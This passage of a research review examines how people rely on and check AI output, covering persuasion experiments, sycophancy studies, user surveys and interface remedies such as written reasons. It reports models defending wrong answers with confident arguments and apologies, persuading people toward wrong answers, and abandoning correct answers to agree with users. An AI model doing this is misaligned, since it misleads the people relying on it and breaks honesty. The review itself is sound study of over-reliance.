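The study also had no comparison group. To show that challenges make a model argue harder, it would have to compare these conversations with equally long ones in which users asked for something else, because models' answers tend to become bloated in long conversations anyway, as Laban and colleagues found with users who only supplied more details. It would also have to test what GPT-4 did when consultants challenged a correct answer. The researchers counted displays of calculation, apologies for small errors and agreement with the user as persuasive tactics, but a model that was right, or was correcting itself honestly, might do all three.

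The third stage may look more common than it is, because a consultant who gets a satisfactory correction after one challenge has no reason to make a second or third. The longest disputes will therefore mostly be those in which the model didn't change its answer. Skills4Good AI says the pattern held in all 132 attempts, which would rule out this explanation, but it gives no breakdown of the attempts.

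The researchers attribute the model's behavior to a design that favors "adoption and stickiness," but this is a hypothesis, because they observed GPT-4's replies and not how OpenAI trained it. A simpler explanation is that the model's evidence hadn't changed. The spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand, and a model asked to justify its answer could easily find more support there. A consultant who asked "Are you sure?" without mentioning the relevant interview gave it no new reason to reconsider.

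Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and an outdated theory of rhetoric. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement. In his view, a model asked to validate its answer imitates how people respond to that request, as its designers intended.

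Downes's point about the model's age is fair, because the study can't show how often current models behave this way. His doubt about the answer is less convincing. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the same brand out of three, which would be surprising if the case were merely a matter of opinion. However, they all worked for BCG, which helped write the case, so they may have shared its habits of analysis, and "correct" here means the answer that a careful reader at BCG would reach. Even a reader who accepts Downes's doubt would want a model's output to include the evidence against its recommendation, instead of only more evidence in favor.

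### When a model argues for right answers and for wrong ones

A controlled experiment included the comparison group that the consulting study lacked. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Of these, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader as they answered, half with another person and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing quiz takers. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

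| Condition | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone (no persuader) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for the wrong one. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers far more often, but each of their puzzles had a tempting wrong answer, and the quiz takers Claude tried to persuade knew that their partner might not be helpful.

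Whether such arguments help on balance depends on how often the model is right. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, quiz takers would get about 69% of the questions right, slightly less than people working alone. Let *q* be the share of questions on which it argues for the right answer. It gains people 12.2 percentage points on those and costs them 15.1 on the others, so they come out ahead when

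12.2*q* > 15.1(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 55%. With a model that argued for the right answer 95% of the time, they would get about 81% right, a gain of nearly 11 points. This assumes that people would respond to each argument as they did in the experiment. If the assumption holds, listening to an accurate model's arguments is usually worthwhile. The danger lies in the exceptions, and a user challenges a model precisely when she suspects that she has found one.

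Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point with each question, mainly because of the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had been at least 80% confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude less often on later questions (60.5% compared with 72.6%). People apparently learned from catching the model in an error. The consultants had much less opportunity to do so because they worked on only one case with AI and didn't find out the answer while working on it.

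Claude's messages were longer than those of the human persuaders, averaging 70 words per question compared with 14, and contained more extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally." Using these words was associated with greater success at persuasion, though Liu, Salvi and colleagues warn that this may reflect other features they did not measure. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave similar results. The model's truthful arguments raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, while its untruthful ones lowered accuracy to 57.8%.

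The models were told to persuade, so the experiment shows how much a model's arguments can affect people, not how often a model defends an error without such instructions. A model that has made a mistake can produce the same confident paragraph as one told to mislead, so the effect doesn't require any intention to deceive.

### Models that give up correct answers

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by abandoning a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. In *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith describe Anthropic research which found that leading assistants can give answers that match a user's views instead of more truthful ones. People can also rate such answers more highly, so training on those ratings may strengthen the tendency. Ferrazzi and Smith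 also cite a study in *Science* in which 11 AI models approved of users' actions in personal disputes much more often than people did. Approving of how someone treated a friend is different from abandoning a correct answer, but in both cases the model's agreement is poor evidence that the user is right.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests for both kinds of failure by presenting models, over several turns, with misleading arguments against correct answers and corrective arguments against wrong ones. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. Testing in both directions matters because a model that never changed its answer would pass a test of misleading arguments even though users could not correct it. The researchers report a worrying trend toward sycophancy in newer models and found that even the best models had weaknesses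 in particular subjects.

"Newer" here means before August 2025. In the 2026 test *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, newer models also scored lower after users suggested a change and then withdrew it, though those users weren't disputing an answer. Neither study reports how often the leading models of late 2026 give up correct facts, and the consulting study doesn't report how often they defend wrong ones. The safest conclusion is that both failures occur, and that how often each occurs depends on the model, the subject and how the user words the challenge.

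The studies that find models too stubborn and those that find them too agreeable differ in what the user says. A consultant who asks for a justification invites the model to argue for its existing answer, while a user who says "I think it's B" gives it a new answer to agree with. GPT-4's replies to the consultants also show that a model can flatter the user without changing its answer in the same message.

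### How much a reply to a challenge is worth

Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a 30% chance that a figure is wrong, and asks the model whether it is sure. How much she should learn from the reply depends on two rates, *R*, the chance that the model stands by a figure that is right, and *W*, the chance that it stands by one that is wrong. If *p* is the chance of error before she asks, then after the model defends the figure it is

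*pW* ÷ (*pW* + (1 − *p*)*R*).

If the model retreats, she replaces *W* with 1 − *W* and *R* with 1 − *R*. These invented rates show what difference the model's habits make when *p* is 30%:

| Kind of model | Stands by right figures (*R*) | Stands by wrong figures (*W*) | Chance of error after a defense | Chance of error after a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 95% | 90% | 29% | 46% |
| Agreeable | 40% | 30% | 24% | 33% |
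| Discerning | 95% | 20% | 8% | 87% |

When the stubborn model defends the figure, the chance that the figure is wrong barely changes, because the model defends nearly everything. When the agreeable model withdraws the figure, the chance rises only from 30% to 33%, because it often withdraws correct figures too. Only the discerning model's reply helps much in judging whether the figure is right, whether it defends the figure or withdraws it. If current models are closer to the discerning model than GPT-4 was, asking them to check their work is more useful than the consulting study implies.

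But the coordinator can't tell from one reply which of the three kinds of model she has, because any of them could apologize for the confusion, show a calculation and sound certain. Unless she knows *R* and *W* for this model and this kind of question, she has little reason to treat it as strong evidence when the model defends its answer or changes it. Asking again in the same conversation adds less than it appears to, since the new reply depends partly on the earlier ones. Her confidence may rise anyway, as confidence did with longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and she may accept an error she had questioned, as some participants did in the moon-crash exercise.

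When a model withdraws an answer, it usually offers another, which can also be wrong. If it changes the 40% to 30%, the coordinator learns that the first figure was doubtful but still has a wrong one. She can avoid relying on the model's figures by asking only for the method and doing the division herself, as the consultant with the growth-rate formula did.

Ferrazzi and Smith recommend validating important work in a separate session or with a second model. The persuasion study similarly suggests "judge agents," models used only to criticize another model's output. A fresh session doesn't contain the earlier answer, which removes one possible reason for the model to repeat it. But it won't catch a mistake that the model would make again from the same material. GPT-4 tended to choose the wrong brand before anyone challenged it, so a new session would probably have produced the same choice.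 A different model might have done better, but consultants still needed to go back to the interview notes to find out whether the recommendation was right.

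## What people say about their own checking

Conversation logs don't record checks made outside the conversation, such as a consultant rereading the interview notes or the food bank's coordinator using a calculator. Researchers can learn about these checks by asking people, who can also explain why they skipped them. The accuracy of the answers depends on people's memory and honesty, and on whether they know what they missed.

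### Three-quarters say they check

In May 2025, a team from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people online, in a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, race, region and income. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. More respondents thought AI never makes typos or grammatical errors (30%) than thought it never gets facts wrong (11%). Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes, so over-reliance can't be mainly due to people not knowing that chatbots make them.

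The researchers then asked whether people check the results, and if so, why and how. People answered in their own words. In 75% of the 890 usable answers, they said they check at least sometimes, including 13% in which they said they always do. In 24%, they said they check rarely or never.

The 75% also includes 250 people who gave a general "yes," which could mean checking every reply or one in fifty. The question received 951 answers, and 950 respondents used generative AI, so the 75% is best read as a share of users, not of all Americans.

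Many people who check AI output said they do it because they know AI makes mistakes, or because it has given them false information before, such as references that didn't exist. Others check when the work is important, when their employer requires it, or when a mistake would embarrass them. Many people who don't check said that they use AI only for unimportant things, or that checking would cancel out the time saved. Some trusted it for poor reasons, such as its access to "the entire internet." Others checked at first but stopped once the answers seemed reliable.

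A quarter of the 890 respondents said they compare the output with other sources. They mostly used search engines and websites, and some opened the links the AI had provided. A few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. The true share may be higher, because people who wrote only "yes, always" may also compare sources without saying so.

### Checking only what looks wrong

In 99 of the answers (11%), people said they check a result when it looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. This saves effort and works for errors that look odd. But Kelley and colleagues warn that it may lead people to skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

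Suppose a report contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. Three of the wrong claims and three of the correct ones look odd to the reader, so she looks up those six. She misses the other seven errors, which are among the 94 claims she didn't look up. Because she never checks claims that look fine, she doesn't learn that she missed any, and finding that half of the claims she checked were wrong suggests to her that she has a good eye for errors.

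This kind of reader is especially likely to miss well-written errors. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that people who feel confident in what they read put less effort into examining it. The coordinator's 40% didn't look suspicious, so she could have followed the rule and still mailed the letter with the error in it.

The rule of looking for odd mistakes may become less useful as models improve. If developers eliminate the absurd mistakes first, a larger share of the remaining ones will look like ordinary sentences. The total number of errors could still fall, but the rule would catch a smaller fraction of them.

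### Which warnings people like

Kelley and colleagues also showed respondents warnings and explanations that a company might put beside a chatbot's output or on a web page about it. Respondents highlighted words they liked or found helpful in one color, and words they didn't in another. For each phrase, the researchers divided the number of people who marked it positively by the number who marked it negatively.

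"Verify the results" had a ratio of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes" and 1.3 for a statement that the tool "can be off the mark." People also responded well to statements that AI is improving and that their feedback helps, but they particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results. The researchers advise companies to tell users what to do and avoid vague, repeated warnings, though they accept that new users may need more reminders. The Ad Council's *GenAI Study*, a summary of the same survey, similarly recommends communicating limitations "without overemphasizing them."

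This is evidence about what people like to read. A ratio of 1.5 means three people marked the phrase positively for every two who marked it negatively, so "disliked" is too strong. More importantly, nobody measured whether any of the texts led people to check. People can approve of "Verify the results" and still ignore it, and an irritating warning might get them to check. Companies that sell chatbots, including Google, also have a commercial reason to prefer the more pleasant text.

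Some respondents asked for information that a one-line warning can't provide: how often AI is wrong, which subjects it handles reliably, and how to check its answers quickly.

### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific pieces of work instead of general habits. They recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three times they had used it, where possible one for creating something, one for finding or working with information and one for getting advice. The researchers removed vague and duplicate examples, which left 936.

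For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and explained their answer. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 examples (59%).

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each factor while holding the others constant. A one-point increase in a factor with coefficient β multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>β</sup>. The last column below shows this for an example that starts with a 60% chance of critical thinking, or odds of 1.5.

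| One point more confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 60% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| One's own ability to do the task | +0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | +0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

The link with confidence in the AI is the strongest of the three and the least likely to be due to chance. Participants' general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the statistical model included their confidence in the AI for the particular task. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude from these results that the effect of confidence on critical thinking depends on what a person is confident in.

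Lee and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't establish causes. Confidence in the AI may make people careless, but people may also be confident because the task is easy and the AI has done it well before. One participant, who wanted a passage to sound more professional, said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant." That may have been reasonable. The researchers didn't measure whether the outputs were correct, so they can't tell justified from misplaced confidence.

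Self-confidence is similarly ambiguous. People who know a subject can compare the output with what they know. But 58 participants described obstacles to inspecting it, such as not knowing enough about the topic, and encouraging someone to feel more confident wouldn't give them that knowledge. Other participants had the knowledge but not the time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they could lose their job if they paused over the results.

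### From producing to verifying

Participants also reported whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Most said each kind took less effort with AI. The share was 79% for understanding and organizing information but only 55% for evaluation. About 16% said evaluation took more effort, compared with 4–5% for each of the other five.

When finding information, 111 participants described saving effort, and 56 described extra work because the AI could be wrong and they had to verify what it told them. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to make things up to support his argument, so he spent valuable time checking them. For problem-solving, participants' explanations suggest that effort moved toward adapting the AI's answer to their situation. Lee and colleagues describe the broader change as a move from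 doing a task to "stewardship," in which a person directs the AI, judges its output and remains responsible for the result.

More than half of the answers rated even evaluation as less effort than before, so the ratings don't support the idea that people now spend the time they save on verification. Verification may take up a larger share of the remaining work without taking more time than it used to. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort in critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the output.

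### What "yes, I check" can mean

Several organizations asked people about checking and related habits in 2026. Clear Spark Digital, a marketing firm, issued the press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), and F-Secure, which sells security software, published *AI chatbots* (2026). Both companies benefit from worrying results. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University poll, and *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey.

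| Source | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | May 2025 | 890 Americans, in their own words | 13% always check; 24% rarely or never do |
| Clear Spark Digital | April 2026 | AI users among 2,127 US adults | 17.4% always verify |
| F-Secure | April 2026 | 1,500 users in the US and UK | 35.5% rarely or never check replies that sound confident |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | US adults who use language models | 51% feel lazy or take easy shortcuts at least some of the time |
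| Haner | Published December 2026 | Americans who get news from chatbots | 57% meet inaccurate information at least sometimes |

The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the rises from 13% to 17.4% and from 24% to 35.5% don't show that people have become more careful or less careful, respectively. Some respondents volunteered the word "always", while others may have picked it from a list, and F-Secure asked specifically about confident replies.

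People also use the word "check" for very different acts. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 125 participants described testing output against clear criteria, such as whether it met the request or whether the code ran. Another 77 described judging qualities such as relevance or practicality. While 114 described comparing information with outside sources or their own expertise, only 23 described examining the sources the AI had cited. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents counted reviewing grammar and tone as checking. The coordinator, who read two versions of her letter closely and corrected the director's name, could truthfully say she had checked it.

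People may also overstate their checking because it sounds responsible. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking just after respondents had rated how often AI gets facts wrong, invents things and makes other mistakes, which made it awkward to answer "no." Lee and colleagues gave their participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, before asking whether they had done any. The examples helped people understand the question, but also showed them what a conscientious worker would say. Even so, about half of the users in the Elon poll admitted to laziness or shortcuts, and one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had never checked "out of laziness."

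The survey figure and Anthropic's finding that users checked facts in only 8.7% of conversations can both be right, because the survey measures the share of people who check, while Anthropic measured the share of conversations that include checking. If 75% of users check sometimes, and do so inside the chat in about one in nine of their conversations, the rate in the logs would be about 8%. Survey respondents could also be answering honestly even though people in experiments often accepted wrong answers, because a person can check and still miss the error.

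### The errors people don't know about

Users can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a user says that about 5% of the claims she reads are wrong. If she catches every error, the true rate is about 5%, but if she catches only one in five, it is about 25%. A less careful user will tend to report fewer errors, and may then trust the model more. The same problem affects Haner's 57%, which depends on how often people see inaccurate news and how often they recognize it.

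Researchers need tasks with known answers to compare people's beliefs about their work with the facts. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside the questions on the screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. In a second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

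| Group | Correct answers | Estimated correct answers | Actual errors | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Second study, ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Second study, no AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points, and people using it overestimated their scores by 3.8 points. The group without AI overestimated by 3.9 points, so overconfidence wasn't limited to people using ChatGPT. People using ChatGPT made fewer errors, but they thought they had made only about 43% as many as they actually did, compared with about 62% for people working alone.

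*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI puts a visible, competent-looking output between people's ability and their judgement of it. A beginner can then produce work that looks like an expert's without the expert's ability. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment didn't vary how polished ChatGPT's answers looked.

Participants' confidence in individual answers did little to help them find mistakes. In the first study of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. Participants who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.21, and the other two measures of AI literacy had no significant link with overestimation, although the paper presents the result for technical knowledge as striking.

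Aalto University also reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, although the 246 participants sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 questions, an average of about 2.4 per question. A few people who sent many prompts could have raised the average, and others may have pasted a question and its answer options separately. After the researchers removed prompts that mostly copied the questions, 3,074 remained, or about 0.6 per question, including greetings as well as requests for clarification. 59% of participants described relying on ChatGPT heavily, typically by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

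Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that requiring several prompts might help people judge their performance. The experiment didn't test this, and people may not use a second prompt to check the first answer. The 31 participants who described ChatGPT as a partner estimated that they got 18.2 questions right on average, the highest estimate of any group, but their average score was 13.1.

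## Experiments that try to make people check

Requiring several prompts, as Welsch suggests, is one way to slow people down before they accept an answer. Researchers have tested others, such as asking users to give reasons, examine a plan or look at sources.

A remedy works if people accept less of the wrong output and still accept the sound output. The second condition matters because it is easy to make people reject more of everything. The food bank's coordinator accepted 14 of the 15 sound claims in her background document and 3 of the 5 wrong ones. A warning that made her reject half of the claims she had accepted, sound and wrong alike, would cut her over-reliance from 60% to 30%. But it would leave her with only 7 sound claims, and about 18% of the claims she kept would still be wrong.

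In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, several interventions had a neutral or negative effect on people's ability to rely on AI appropriately. Neither common types of explanation nor showing how uncertain the AI was had any effect.

### Forcing functions before chatbots

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in an interface that makes the user think before accepting an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

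Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice about food. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three designs with forcing functions, they had to click, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion.

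When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing functions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing functions. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice left people worse off than no advice, even with the forcing functions.

Over all the questions, participants found the right ingredient about equally often with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing functions (57%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can roughly estimate that forcing functions lowered accuracy on the questions it got right from 72% to 67%. This suggests that people doubted good advice as well as bad, and so lost most of what they had gained on the questions the AI got wrong.

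Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing functions mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of fully correct replacements rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for other people. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure.

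When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore remove the steps that worked.

### Giving a reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a forcing function for writing in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analyzing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions, four sound and four with a planted flaw:

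- an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal, with the main hypothesis after a long background section

In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%. Flawed suggestions therefore made up about 32% of all the suggestions they accepted, compared with 45% in the other group. The difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, and the data don't rule out that requiring reasons made students accept slightly fewer of them.

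A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much as in commercial writing tools. Because of a set-up error, students who chose "some" couldn't select more than one suggestion, so only their initial choice of "some" is usable. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, which suggests that extra clicks alone don't make people more selective. Among students who gave reasons, 16% accepted everything, although the difference from 31% was not quite statistically significant.

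All the students saw a note saying that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but nearly a third of students in two of the groups still accepted everything. Kelley and colleagues asked people whether they liked such warnings, whereas this experiment recorded what people did after seeing one. Because every student saw the note, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect.

The students' reasons were often shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" or "reasonable," and one accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence" was "always nice." Others repeated the benefits described in the suggestion. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary."

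Even students who rejected the invented theory often missed what was wrong with it. In 24 responses, they objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and in 18 of these they gave no other reason. Only 14 responses mentioned that the theory might be false. A student who rejects a fabrication because it contradicts her argument may well accept one that supports it.

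If the reasons were so shallow, the benefit may have come partly from the extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes when they gave no reasons and five minutes when they did. Being asked for reasons may also make students suspect that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues point out that suspicion alone should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, which it didn't. To separate the effects of reasoning and time, they propose a control group that spends as long writing something unrelated to the decision.

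As in other planted-error experiments, the 41% doesn't measure how often people accept bad advice in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI systems show users a plan of the steps they will take to produce a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice errors. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts generated by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

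The participants worked in four groups:

| Group | People | What they did before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No forcing function | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step and identified what the AI had assumed in it |
| "What if" | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the "what if" questions |

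The researchers then read participants' feedback to see whether participants had recognized the errors. Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The only statistically significant difference was between these two groups, and neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed." The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer questions about assumptions to "what if" questions. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong, because the experiment doesn't establish that asking it works better than asking nothing.

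The result is harder to interpret because an analysis in the appendix reverses it. That analysis adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy (33%) and the "what if" group the highest (58%). It also reverses the results for tasks, with higher accuracy on the tasks that contained errors. Since both orders are reversed, the researchers may have accidentally scored wrong judgements as right in this analysis. The paper calls the two sets of results consistent and doesn't explain the contradiction.

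Interviews with another 12 people suggest why a question about assumptions might help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The question led them back to a step in the plan that relied on information missing from the source material. One participant said that "what if" questions interrupted their thinking by requiring them to imagine a different outcome.

If the plan for the coordinator's letter had included the step "state how much demand has risen," a question about assumptions might have led her to ask where the figure would come from. But she might only have imagined a less persuasive letter when asked what would happen if that step failed.

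### Documents, passages and explanations

An interface can give users material for checking an answer instead of asking them questions. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of material in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 70% of the answers were correct.

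One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

| Material | Answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Model-written explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

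Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate, so they conclude that people relied on the AI too much with the explanations and too little with the passages. But someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would also meet this standard. The table contains enough information to estimate over-reliance (*O*) and under-reliance separately. Acceptance and accuracy both include the correct answers that people accepted, so subtracting accuracy from acceptance leaves only the wrong answers and gives

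*O* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

On this estimate, people given the full article accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the correct ones. People given the passages accepted about 19% of the wrong answers and rejected about 16% of the correct ones, while those given the explanations accepted about 60% and rejected about 2%. The groups made very different mistakes, but their overall accuracy was similar, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. They were about equally confident in their judgements.

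The explanations mattered most for answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats to an animal. They also increased people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, though people trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the passages.

This wasn't a fair test of a second model as a checker. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes identified an answer as wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people more. Participants given passages or explanations also couldn't open the full article, though people often can in practice.

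### Signals about sources and about copying

Zhang and colleagues tested a display that showed how many of a text's claims had support and listed sources. The 81 participants each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated each text's accuracy from 0 to 10. Each participant saw one text with the display, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with neither. Some texts were fluent but fabricated, such as a history of silk that mentioned a fictional Hua dynasty.

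| What readers saw | Average rating of fabricated texts | Average rating of accurate texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Display of sources | 3.93 | 8.08 |

From the text alone, readers did not detectably distinguish the two. With the display, they rated accurate texts more than four points higher.

However, the researchers had set the display to be right every time. They also built a program to calculate the score by searching for support for each claim and checking whether the model contradicted itself when it answered the same question five times. In a test on 200 generated answers, the program scored a truthful answer higher than a false one only about 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Web searches can find plenty of support for a popular misconception. If people trusted the program's score as much as participants trusted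 the always-correct display, it would often mislead them.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the topics of the texts differed between conditions. The only fabricated text with the display was about matcha, and the only accurate text with neither the display nor the label was about quantum computing. If readers found quantum computing harder to believe, that would have lowered the rating for accurate texts without the display.

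Showing people how uncertain a model is about its answer can also discourage them from checking for themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying this uncertainty and found that people who saw one of them opened source links less often than people who saw no uncertainty display.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, designed an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI output they have consulted. They first asked 47 people to write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one of two tasks. One of their measures of similarity is

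word overlap = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either.

Average overlap was 0.108 when people saw the suggestion and 0.093 when they didn't. The increase came mainly from the task in which the AI gave a complete answer. An outline had little effect on people's wording.

Only four students then tried the editor. One pasted in AI text, saw a bar jump, and found this helpful. Another tried to lower the bars, and a third noticed that they "could rely more" on the AI.

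The editor may make writers more aware of what they borrow, but the researchers didn't test whether it helps them catch errors. Similarity is a poor guide to accuracy, because a writer can paraphrase a false claim or copy a true one. The formula also counts only words made of letters, so changing the coordinator's 40% to 25% wouldn't affect her score.

### Errors caught, sound output lost and time spent

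The following table compares each remedy only with the alternative in its own experiment, because the tasks and errors differed.

| Remedy and comparison | Wrong output accepted | Sound output rejected | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions, compared with immediate advice | 64% → 48% | Not given; accuracy when the AI was right fell by about 5 points (estimate) | Participants found the system more complex |
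| Written reasons, compared with decisions alone | 65% → 41% | 19% → 14% (could be chance) | About 3 minutes more for eight decisions |
| Questions about assumptions, compared with "Proceed" | Lower, but could be chance | Lower, but could be chance | No clear difference in overall mental effort |
| Retrieved passages, compared with the full article | 26% → 19% (estimate) | 9% → 16% (estimate) | 13 seconds less per answer |
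| Model-written explanations, compared with the full article | 26% → 60% (estimate) | 9% → 2% (estimate) | 20 seconds less per answer |
| Display of sources, compared with text only | Rated 2.4 points lower | Sound texts rated 2.3 points higher | Not given |
| Similarity editor | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The evidence is strongest for written reasons, which clearly reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions, with no sign that students accepted fewer sound ones. The source display might work better if someone could build an accurate one.

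The right choice also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong items, *a* the drop in over-reliance and *b* the rise in under-reliance. If accepting a wrong item costs *L*, rejecting a sound one costs *S* and the extra time per item costs *c*, the remedy is worthwhile when

*p* × *a* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *S* + *c*.

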